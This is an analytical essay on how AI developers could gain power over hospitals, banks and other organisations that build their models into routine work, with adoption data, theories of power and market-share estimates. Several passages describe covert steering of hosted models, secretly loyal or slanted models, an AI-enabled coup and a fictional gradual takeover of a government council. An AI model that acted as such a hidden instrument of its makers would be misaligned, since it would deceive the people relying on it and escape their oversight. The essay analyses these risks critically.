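# How a few AI developers could gain power over society through models built into other organisations' operations

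## How AI models become part of other organisations' work

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer system that can write, summarise, translate, program and sort information across many subjects. A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones. Hospitals, banks, government agencies and ordinary businesses use these models, sometimes casually and sometimes in routine work such as keeping records or answering customers. A company that trains such a model and controls its later versions is a *developer*. An organisation that uses the model in its own work is a *deployer*. Whether a few developers could gain power over society depends partly on how their models become part of deployers' work and how much of that work would stop without them.

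### From the chip to the patient

Several companies usually stand between the computing power and the person whom a decision affects. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts with chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure fill data centres with those chips and rent out the capacity. Developers need that capacity to train a model and then to run it. An *integrator* builds the developer's model into its own product, as a maker of hospital record software might. The deployer buys that product. The chain ends with a patient, a borrower or a benefit claimant, who may never use the software.

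AI supply relationships are more tangled than the word "chain" suggests. Google trains models, runs a cloud and sells office software, so it can supply a firm with models, rent it computing power and compete with it. Cen and colleagues therefore draw a network, in which one organisation is upstream of another if its inputs materially enable the other's AI work. They used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations. Some of the links are indirect. According to one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. For most of the other five, they could no longer check the sources. The network covers large developers most thoroughly and leaves out private deals. A link also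 shows only that one organisation supplies another, not how much the customer would lose without it.

Suppose a doctor at a small clinic opens a patient's file before an appointment and clicks a button marked "summarise". The record software adds standing instructions to the last few years of notes and sends everything over the internet to a data centre. There, a cloud company's machines pass the text through the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produced, and generate a summary a word or part of a word at a time. Filters may check both the request and the answer. A few seconds later, the summary appears in the file. The doctor reads it and asks the patient about the blood thinner on the list, but does not ask about last winter's fall, because the summary left it out.

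The clinic has a contract with the software maker and quite possibly with no other company in the chain. Its staff may not know which developer's model wrote the summary, or that the software maker switched to a newer version last month.

### Who runs the model and who instructs it

The clinic has *hosted access*, meaning that the developer or a cloud company runs the model and can change it or switch it off. OpenAI, for example, also sells its models through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business offers models from several developers. OpenAI (2026) reported in December that its models had grown faster there than any other provider's, after less than six months on the service.

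An organisation can instead run its own copy of a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable machines can download such an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer's permission. A hospital that does so keeps the same version until its own staff replace it. However, the hospital must provide the machines, keep the system secure and notice when the model has fallen behind newer ones, and it still needs some developer to produce the next model. As a middle option, many organisations could rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. If that company ends the service, the customer can run the same weights elsewhere.

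Running the model is separate from instructing it. The doctor's summary reflects instructions from three organisations, written at different times. The developer first trains the model, which gives it its knowledge and habits, including how readily it mentions doubt. The developer also sets rules about what the model should refuse or handle with care, and enforces them through further training, hidden text or filters. The integrator then writes a prompt, a block of standing instructions sent with each request, which tells the model to list medicines first, stay under 200 words and not propose a diagnosis. The clinic adds its own limited settings last. These might determine which staff see the button, which notes the software may include, and whether a clinician has to sign the result.

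Developers generally train their models to put the developer's rules above the integrator's prompt, and the prompt above the user's input. The instructions with higher priority tend to be harder for customers to see. A clinic using the integrator's product can read its own settings, but it usually cannot read the prompt and has no practical way to inspect the training. A change by the developer can therefore affect every product built on a hosted model without changing any clinic's settings.

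### Four depths of use

How much this matters depends on how the deployer has arranged its work around the model. The model can be integrated at four depths: as an optional tool, as a fixed step in a workflow, as a source of rankings or recommendations that staff usually follow, or as an agent that acts.

A "summarise" button that condenses notes for doctors is an optional tool. If the model stopped working at noon, doctors would read the notes themselves and run late that afternoon. If the summaries got worse, some doctors would stop using the button.

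When the model is a fixed step, the work can't continue until the model has done its part. Suppose the clinic produces its bills from notes that the model drafts after every visit. Every patient's record then passes through the model, whatever an individual doctor thinks of it. Without the model, the clinic would have to have people do the drafting and coding again, or fall behind on billing. If the model changed, perhaps by starting to describe symptoms as milder, the change would affect every record, though a doctor who compared the note with the visit could still catch it. From this depth on, the model is *built-in*, meaning that routine work passes through it and changes or stops if the model does.

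A model's recommendation can have more effect than a fixed step in a process, even if it looks less intrusive. Suppose a model sorts a clinic's patient messages by urgency. A nurse formally decides whom to call, but starts at the top of the list and runs out of time before reaching the bottom. If the model stopped, the clinic would fall back on order of arrival or an older rule. If the model changed, different patients would get the early calls, but each call would still look reasonable on its own, so someone would have to compare whole lists over weeks to notice. This arrangement increases *delegation*, the share of decisions in which people follow the model's output without using their own judgement.

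赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, describes a credit-risk tool that an OpenAI engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA build. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, partly because the engineer added AI agents to review the output of other agents. These figures don't show how deeply the tool is built into BBVA's work, which would depend on how often the bank's analysts overrule it.

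An *agent* carries out a series of actions itself. At a clinic, it might file the insurer's authorisation form, book the scan, and update the patient's record. If it stops, somebody has to find out which actions were half finished, and people can take over the work only if the clinic still has staff who know the procedure. If the agent's behaviour changes, its actions may have consequences before anyone reviews them. A model's importance depends on what it is used for as well as how deeply it is built into the work. An agent that reorders printer paper matters less than a model whose ranking determines which patients see a cardiologist.

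### How deep use goes in late 2026

In October 2026, 56.8% of businesses in a large American sample paid for an AI product, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The sample comes from the payment records of Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and expenses.

Spending on AI is uneven across departments and firms. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, which Kharazian attributes to coding agents. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200, some 600 times as much as the median firm. In the same data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. This suggests that most organisations that buy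 AI could keep operating if they suddenly lost it.

The dollar figures are only a rough guide to how deeply organisations rely on AI models. Programming uses a great deal of computation, while a model that reads a few lines per patient and sorts a queue uses very little, so an organisation can spend little on a model and still depend on it heavily. Prices also change, and Kharazian reports a 21% fall in the average price per unit of text in a single month. The data also leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, so the clinic with the "summarise" button would not count as an AI buyer. Spending can also overstate use, because a firm can pay for subscriptions that its staff rarely open (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

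Official figures are lower because they cover a more representative range of businesses. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a digest of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 24.6% said yes for the period from 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Older Census figures are not comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services. Asking about any business function immediately raised the count.

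In the Census data, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, which is above the national average. In Ramp's payment data, the sector ranks fifth of the seven industries that the St. Louis Fed lists. We would expect this gap if clinics were getting AI through their existing software instead of buying it from developers, but the two samples differ in many ways, so the gap alone does not prove it.

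None of these percentages measures how deeply firms use AI, though surveys of its effects come a little closer. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, yet the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Similarly, Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of answers to the Census Bureau's question about jobs in the winter of 2025–26 were "no change". A firm can route its work through a model without dismissing anyone, so unchanged headcounts are weak evidence of shallow use, but they do make it unlikely that many firms had handed whole jobs to agents by then.

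The one recent shift outside engineering is in customer service and support teams, whose share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suggests this may be because they are installing chatbots. A chatbot that answers a company's customers is at least a fixed step, and it is an agent if it also issues refunds.

### Engineers from the developer

AI developers have begun sending engineers into other organisations to build their models more deeply into those organisations' work. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls, with more than $4 billion of initial investment and about 150 engineers from Tomoro, a consultancy it had agreed to buy (OpenAI, 2026). Each engagement begins with a study of where AI would be most valuable, after which the customer's managers and OpenAI's staff choose a few workflows. The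 engineers then work inside the organisation, connecting OpenAI's models to its data, tools and business processes. By July a second acquisition was set to bring the total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

Anthropic has a similar venture, now called Ode, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the venture is aimed at mid-sized organisations such as community banks and regional health systems. Its example is a network of physician practices, where engineers build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurers' approvals. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) values Ode at $1.5 billion and describes its approach as "Claude-first", meaning that it uses Anthropic's Claude by default and rivals'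 models where Claude is unsuitable. Google is also hiring such engineers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026).

In these businesses, the developer, or a company it controls or part-owns, becomes the integrator, so it can write the prompt as well as train the model, and can have a say in which tasks pass through the model. The businesses still reach few customers. According to 赵, OpenAI's teams place one to five engineers with a customer for months or years, so even 500 engineers could serve only 100 to 500 customers at a time. OpenAI says more than a million businesses have adopted its products. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that the ventures are still working out how to charge and how to hire enough people.

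### How fast organisations absorb a model

Developers' need to send engineers fits a broader argument about how quickly AI will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and a better model does not shorten them unless somebody also reforms the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with older technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where they count electricity and the internet as "normal" despite their enormous effects.

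If Kapoor and colleagues are right, organisations will come to depend on these models for core operations later than the models' abilities alone would suggest, and some will do so sooner than others. A software company can rebuild its work around a coding agent in months, while a hospital has to settle who signs off, who is liable and what happens when the network fails. The researchers give no timetable, and surveys so far are consistent with their view, but there are two reasons to think that organisations could become dependent on the models before they visibly reorganise around them.

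AI models can spread quickly through software suppliers and through competition. When a maker of record software adds model-drafted notes to its standard product, an update can make them a fixed step in the work of thousands of clinics. The software maker does most of the organisational work, and does it only once. This works less well for agents, which need permissions and some agreement about who is to blame when something goes wrong. Competition can also speed up adoption, because managers who see rivals cut costs may approve uses of AI that their own procedures would once have held up for years. Among firms with 250 or more employees, AI use rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to Willison's averages.

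Slow adoption is also a cause for concern, because an organisation that needs three years to rearrange its work around a model may need a long time to rearrange it again. How hard it is for customers to leave then matters more than how long adoption took.

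## What it means for a developer to have power over outcomes

One developer's model could run in every hospital in a country, summarising records, drafting letters and sorting referrals by urgency. The developer might never have used this position to influence a hospital's decisions and might have no plans to. It would have power under some of the definitions that sociologists, political scientists and philosophers have proposed, but not under others.

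### A developer that never interferes

Many later writers borrow their definition of power from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Under this definition the quiet developer may have a great deal of power, because the test is whether it would get its way if it tried. Weber distinguished power from authority, which requires that people obey a command because it is a command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if it can also give them orders and expect them to obey. The hospital developer has no authority in this sense, because a nurse who works down the model's list is not obeying the company and may not know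 its name.

The American sociologist Richard Emerson objected to calling any person or firm "powerful" in general. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, since someone can dominate one neighbour and give way to another. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson's central claim is that it equals B's dependence on A:

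power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants something A controls and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, after accounting for the expense and effort of switching. A deployer's *dependence* on a developer is therefore how much it would lose, and for how long, if it had to do without that developer.

A developer whose model is used in every hospital may still have little power over them. If doctors use the model only for optional summaries and could replace it in a week, the developer could extract almost nothing from them. But if referrals and billing would stop without the model and replacing it would take two years, the developer could probably get a higher price, more patient data or a say in which further tasks go through the model.

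Each party in a relationship depends on the other, and Emerson measures the stronger party's advantage as the difference between the two dependences. A developer depends very little on an ordinary customer. Kharazian's payment records suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their revenue from a very small share of businesses, so losing one clinic would barely affect either company. Emerson lists four ways to narrow such a gap. The weaker party can want the thing less, find it elsewhere, make the stronger party value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. A hospital that keeps staff who can sort referrals by hand is using the second method, because it still wants the sorting done but has another way to get it. Hospitals that negotiate a single contract together are using the fourth method.

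Emerson's equation fits threats better than deception. He expected power to be visible only when A demands something that B does not want to give. A hospital that could change supplier tomorrow depends little on the developer, yet if the developer quietly altered the ranking today, the hospital would not resist, because it would not know about the change.

Political scientists had a related argument about power that nobody sees, which Lukes sorts into three views in *Power* (2005; first published in 1974). Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven in the 1950s about urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations, and counted whose proposals won. Under Dahl's method, the quiet developer has no power because it has never won a dispute. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up. For example, if the urgency ranking can't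 take into account that a patient lives alone, nobody argues against counting that fact because nobody raises it.

Lukes went further and argued that the powerful can shape what other people want. Junior doctors who have only ever read model-written summaries might come to think that a good summary has that format, and so not complain about it. This influence is hard to prove, because the format might also be good. Under attack from Dahl's followers, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a researcher who observes no conflict has to treat agreement as genuine. Lukes rejects this, but he then needs a way to know what the doctors would otherwise have wanted. He also corrected a mistake in his 1974 account, which defined power by its exercise against someone's interests. He now calls power a capacity that its holder may never use or need to use.

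Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, applied a similar idea to whole economies. In *States and Markets* (1988), which Gwynn quotes in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, she described structural power as the power "to decide how things shall be done". She traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Control over knowledge included setting the terms on which others get access to it. A developer sets such terms whenever it chooses a price, a usage rule or a default setting.

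Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, want to revive Strange's framework with knowledge at its centre, but they concede that it has gaps. Strange never defined a "structure", and critics found no convincing account of how her four structures affect one another. In the hospitals' case, the bigger problem is that "structural power" describes almost any large supplier of something technical, so we can't use it to identify which suppliers to worry about.

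Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* gives a reason to worry about a developer's power even if the developer never uses it. The paper compares three ideas of freedom. For Thomas Hobbes, a person loses freedom in a choice only when something blocks the option they prefer. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, so he required every door to be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors at will, because the person could then go through only with the doorkeeper's permission. He calls the doorkeeper's power standby control, and living under it *domination*. Hospitals that depend on a developer's model may not be free by Pettit's standard, even if the developer never interferes and they are therefore free by Berlin's.

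A developer's power over outcomes depends largely on what it could do without being penalised. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which a dominating party can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices that someone else is in a position to make. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that treating the mere capacity to interfere as domination covers far too many cases. A strong stranger on an empty street could rob me, but it would be odd to say that every such stranger dominates me. The paper adds that limiting the definition to actual interference would give up what was distinctive about the idea.

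The condition about impunity helps here, though it makes domination a matter of degree. A developer that would face lawsuits, a regulator and departing customers within a week is like a stranger on a well-policed street, while one whose changes nobody could trace is like the doorkeeper. It also matters who controls the restriction. Pettit does not count a hindrance that is under the control of the person it affects, so a filter that the hospital asked for and can switch off does not make the hospital less free.

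Hamilton applies the idea to social media and advertising companies. Users cannot hold these companies to account, and governments struggle to do so because the companies work across borders and change their products quickly. Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that automation can reduce domination, since an algorithm has no will of its own and removes the official's discretion, mood and pride from the decision. But they add that people must be able to challenge the result, or the algorithm may simply pass on the will of its creators. In a hospital, a model might free patients from the whims of a receptionist while exposing them to the will of a company they have never heard of.

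Weber, Emerson, Pettit and Lukes in his later work all accept that someone can have power without using it. We can combine their accounts by saying that a developer has power over outcomes to the extent that it could shift what deployers do in a direction it chooses, while the people affected could not stop it or could do so only with great difficulty or loss. Whether the quiet developer has this power depends on contracts, staffing and software, which differ between hospitals.

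### What counts as deliberate influence

A developer could use this power in two main ways. *Steering* means changing an installed model's behaviour so that deployers' outcomes shift in a chosen direction. *Withholding* means refusing, suspending, limiting or setting conditions on access to a model. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, as Lukes reports them, steering is manipulation, in which people comply without recognising the source or exact nature of the demand. Threatening to withhold is coercion, in which people comply under threat of losing something. Steering therefore works best when the deployer, such as a hospital, does not know about it, while a threat to withhold works only if the deployer hears it.

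Suppose the developer signs a deal with a maker of heart monitors and adjusts its model to suggest that maker's device slightly more often. This is steering, because the developer chose a direction and the hospitals' decisions moved that way. If the developer instead doubles its price and the hospitals pay, it has market power. Patients may suffer if a hospital cuts something else to cover the increase, but the developer has not chosen which patients get which device.

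Many hospitals can also fail at once by accident. A faulty update might drop the decimal points from drug doses at 300 hospitals on the same morning. This could do far more harm than the monitor deal, but it would serve nobody's purpose.

Unintended bias is harder to tell from steering, because its effects also run in one direction. Doctors may have written shorter notes about patients who spoke through an interpreter, and a model trained on those notes might rank such patients as less urgent. Nobody planned this, but suppose the developer discovers the pattern and leaves it alone because a fix would delay a product launch. Lukes quotes the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who argued that when people in pivotal positions fail to act, that failure is itself an act. Once the developer knows about the bias, it is partly the developer's choice, although an outsider would struggle to prove what the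 developer knew and when.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, similarly notes that AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because no one thought about how their training might skew them. A hospital that sees only the model's output could not tell which had happened.

80,000 Hours also describes an automated military coup. In one version, someone trains military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a small group, which then uses them to seize a government by force. Such a coup depends on control of weapons, while steering depends on people continuing their ordinary work and trusting the software's output.

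Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) and systemic risks that no single actor intended. They place power concentration in the systemic group. The monitor deal doesn't fit there, since a person made the decision. But the deal was worth signing because hundreds of hospitals had separately chosen the same supplier, and that situation could have arisen without anyone intending it.

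### A textbook publisher and an electricity company

Other suppliers have had great influence or been indispensable for a long time, and two of them test whether AI developers are any different.

A publisher that supplied the history textbook for nearly every school would affect what millions of people believe for the rest of their lives. Weber remarked that schools help determine which forms of speech and writing people regard as correct, and that they also influence character. On Lukes's account, such a publisher is very powerful. Still, it cannot alter a printed copy after the sale. Any parent can read the same page as the pupil, and a teacher can tell the class that the page is wrong. The publisher's influence therefore works slowly and in public. If the book moves to a tablet, and the publisher can revise it overnight and show different pupils different versions, most of those protections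 disappear and the publisher begins to resemble the developer of a hosted model.

An electricity company presents the opposite difficulty. A hospital depends on electricity more than on any AI model, so Emerson's equation implies that the company has great power over it. Yet people don't generally worry that the company will decide which patients see a cardiologist. Electricity is the same whatever it runs, so the company can cut the hospital off but cannot steer its decisions. Regulators also commonly control the company's terms and restrict disconnection, so it could not make demands of a hospital at will and with impunity. In addition, the hospital keeps a generator in case the supply fails.

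Nothing physical stops AI developers from changing a model's output after another organisation has built the model into its operations, because they can send the new output over the same connection as the old. How far the law limits them varies between countries and uses.

### The argument in five premises

The concern about developers combines several claims, each of which could be false on its own:

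1. A few developers supply most of the models that organisations use.
2. Essential institutions, such as hospitals, banks and government agencies, delegate decisions to those models.
3. The developers can alter or stop the models after installation.
4. Deployers cannot leave quickly.
5. Outsiders would not notice misuse, or could not prevent it.

If all five hold, a few developers could shape everyday outcomes without the wider consent of the people affected. This conclusion is about what developers could do, and they may have little reason to do it. A company that sells to hospitals depends on their trust, and one exposed scandal might cost it more than years of quiet steering could earn. That makes misuse less likely, perhaps much less. It is less reassuring over a long period, because a new owner, a government order or a bad financial year could change the company's motives faster than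 a hospital can change its software.

Steering, withholding and the kind of influence Strange and Lukes had in mind each depend on different premises. In the third, a developer sets the defaults that everyone else works with and never changes them again.

| Premise | Steering | Withholding | Setting defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Needed only for large scale | Needed, unless rivals are unsuitable | Needed |
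| Delegation | Needed | Not needed if work passes through the model | Needed, at least in part |
| Control after installation | Needed, to alter the model | Needed, to stop the model | Not needed |
| Slow exit | Matters after discovery | Needed | Makes the defaults last |
| Weak outside checks | Needed: nobody notices | Needed: nobody can prevent it | Not needed |

A hospital that requires human judgement protects itself against steering but may still be exposed to withholding. Even if a doctor reads and corrects every letter the model drafts, the hospital gets no more drafts when the model stops. A hospital that contracts with two suppliers can withstand one supplier's threat to withdraw its model, but that developer can still steer every decision that passes through its model until somebody notices.

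The argument has a gap for open-weight models. If a hospital runs its own copy of a model, the developer cannot alter or stop that copy. But the developer could have trained a slant into the model before releasing it, like the secret loyalties that 80,000 Hours describes. This would produce the same outcomes as steering the model after release, even though the developer would no longer control it. However, the developer would have to guess in advance what it would want, and could not remove the slant if somebody started looking for it.

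The premise about outsiders covers both people who don't see the misuse and people who see it but can't act. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) illustrates the second case with central banks, whose independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. A formal right to overrule is not enough if nobody can use it in practice. The paper is about hypothetical AI systems far more capable than their overseers, where institutional reform may not help because the gap in ability is itself the source of domination. Hospital regulators face a milder version of this problem if they have a legal right to audit a model but no staff who could do it.

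### Counting what steering could change

Steering can involve very small changes to a very large number of decisions, so it helps to have a rough measure of its reach:

outcomes changed = N × s × d × c × T

N is the number of relevant decisions that institutions make each day, and s is the developer's share of them. d is delegation, the share in which people simply follow the model, and c is the average change in the probability of the outcome when they do. T is the number of days until somebody reverses the change.

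As an illustration with invented numbers, take a country whose hospitals make 1,000,000 referral decisions a day. One developer's model handles half of them, and staff follow it 80% of the time, which gives 400,000 decisions a day. The developer makes the model slightly less willing to recommend a specialist, so that a patient who had a 30% chance of a referral now has a 28% chance. The change in probability is 0.02, which means that about 8,000 patients a day miss a referral they would have had. If it lasts for 90 days:

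1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 90 = 720,000

Now give the developer a tenth of the decisions instead of half, and suppose that the hospitals reverse the change after ten days:

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 10 = 16,000

The developer's conduct is the same in both cases, but the result differs by a factor of 45. The terms correspond roughly to the premises. Concentration among suppliers raises s, and d is the degree of delegation. The developer's ability to alter the model determines c, while T depends on how soon someone notices and how quickly the hospitals can switch. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the total even when the others are high.

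A large change attracts attention, so c and T tend to move in opposite directions. If the developer had cut referrals by 20 percentage points and the hospitals had stopped it after five days, it would have changed 400,000 outcomes, fewer than the two-point change did in ninety days.

A two-point change is hard to notice from inside one institution. If a clinic makes ten of these decisions a day and follows the model in eight, it follows the model 720 times in 90 days. It would expect 216 referrals from those decisions at the old rate and about 202 at the new one. Chance alone commonly moves such a total by about 12, so the clinic would see nothing unusual. Someone who pooled the records of 100 such clinics would expect 1,440 fewer referrals, more than ten times the usual variation in the pooled total. They would almost certainly notice the drop if they knew the old rate and nothing else had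 changed. The length of T may therefore depend more on whether anyone compares clinics than on how alert each one is.

The measure has serious omissions. It doesn't account for stakes, so a late appointment letter counts as much as a missed cancer. It also doesn't account for the direction in which outcomes change, so an accidental bias, a change that benefits patients and a secret deal with a device maker could all produce the same figure of 720,000.

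The product also hardly reflects the power to withhold service. A developer might persuade a health ministry to drop a planned regulation by threatening to suspend service, without changing any referrals. A developer that never interferes has a c of zero, which makes the whole product zero. To measure its power, we have to use the change it could impose if it chose to, which is much harder to know.

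### From many small outcomes to lasting control

Some writers fear a far larger outcome, in which a few people gain lasting control over nearly everyone else. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) start from Weber's definition of power and split the danger into three components. In the first, one actor or a small group acquires power through AI. In the second, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people. In the third, the result becomes so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Built-in models could contribute to each component. Stead and Hobbs suggest that whoever controls AI services that governments and industries depend on might use that position to dictate terms and resist regulation.

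Entrenchment could follow if alternatives to those services disappeared, or if leaders no longer needed other people. Heads of state have always relied on generals and officials, and company heads on boards and senior staff, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs think loyal AI systems could replace much of that support and remove this check on leaders' power.

80,000 Hours gives a fictional example of how this might happen. In 2029, a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its lead grows. It supplies a government council with security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, the executives of Apex and one other company could openly take over the council, but they don't need to, because thousands of small nudges in risk assessments and recommendations have already aligned its major decisions with their wishes.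 Steering at the top of government affects far fewer decisions than steering in a hospital, but the stakes are enormous, so the measure above would give a low figure for the most dangerous case.

80,000 Hours bases the story on three routes to power that it expects to reinforce one another: seizing institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, and weakening people's ability to understand what is happening. It also gives three reasons why the result might last. If machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force. An AI-run government could preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. A single world power would have no foreign rivals.

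*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control without anyone planning it. It gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. People deliberately steer these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have to keep them reasonably well. Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and this income makes them customers whom businesses want to please.

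If AI replaces human work, the need for people declines. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose to firms that don't, so each has a reason to delegate more, even if they all dislike where this leads. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that gain can spend money on politics to win favourable policies, which make them richer. People might stay comfortable for some time while their share of influence shrinks. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can no longer secure even basic necessities.

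This account explains how organisations could become unable to stop using AI models even if no developer traps them, but it gives much less reason to think developers would gain power. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power may pass to the AI systems themselves, in which case the companies' executives might lose control along with everyone else.

The weakest step in the argument is from shifting many ordinary outcomes to disabling the institutions that could stop it. A developer that changed 720,000 referrals would have done serious harm, but it would not control the courts, the army or its competitors. To gain that control by steering, it would have to influence ministers, judges and generals. Their rivals have strong reasons to check the advice these officials receive, and could use another company's model to do so.

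80,000 Hours acknowledges much of this. It says that seizing one institution may be a long way from making all the important decisions, that interfering with people's understanding would probably not be enough by itself, and that people who hold power now will fight to keep it. The more extreme scenarios in its profile mostly depend on one developer getting far ahead of the rest, usually because AI automates AI research, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this feedback loop might be weak.

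Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI displacing most human work. Yotzov and colleagues found little sign of that so far in their survey of executives. This doesn't refute the argument, because past employment is a poor guide to the effects of much more capable systems, but the argument's main step is still a forecast. Stead and Hobbs map the possible routes without estimating how likely any of them is.

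The five-premise argument does not depend on this step. A developer could spend years influencing who gets a scan or a loan without coming close to controlling a government.

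## How many independent suppliers there are

The first premise is that a few developers supply most of the models that organisations use. Market shares can test this, but we also need to know how independent the suppliers' models are in their decisions. Five employers might use models from five developers and still turn away the same applicants, because the models make the same mistakes.

### Shares of business spending

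Economists often summarise market shares with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI. They square each supplier's percentage share and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates what businesses spend on hosted models. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November, Anthropic had 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%:

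55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% adds almost nothing to the HHI if many small suppliers share it, and 25 points if one supplier has it all. The HHI is therefore between about 4,070 and 4,090, the same as in a market with a little over 2.4 suppliers of equal size. On Menlo's 2025 shares, it was about 2,800. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Officials use this threshold to help decide which mergers to examine closely, and it is not illegal for a company to operate in a market above it.

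Menlo, a venture capital firm, ranks Anthropic first, while Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, ranks OpenAI first. Each invests in the company it ranks first. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 56% of these companies' spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* also gives the shares that the executives expected for 2026.

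| Estimate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770–2,910 | about 3.5 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,070–4,090 | about 2.4 |
| Executives' forecast for 2026, from The Decoder | 18% | 53% | 18% | 3,460–3,580 | about 2.8 |

Timing can't explain all of the disagreement between Menlo, which put OpenAI's share at 27% in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz, which put it at 56% in January 2026. The two firms looked at different customers. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed large companies and left out startups, including AI coding startups, which probably buy a lot from Anthropic. The firms may also have counted different purchases, and both have a reason to overstate the share of the developer they invested in. They still agree on the point that matters most for the premise, which is that three developers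 take at least 88% of the money in every row of the table.

Kharazian's payment records from Ramp give a third ranking. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in the sample paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. These are not market shares, because one business can pay several developers, and a firm with one subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of the buyers, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. The records can show how many businesses already have an account with a second developer, but not how much of their work depends on the first.

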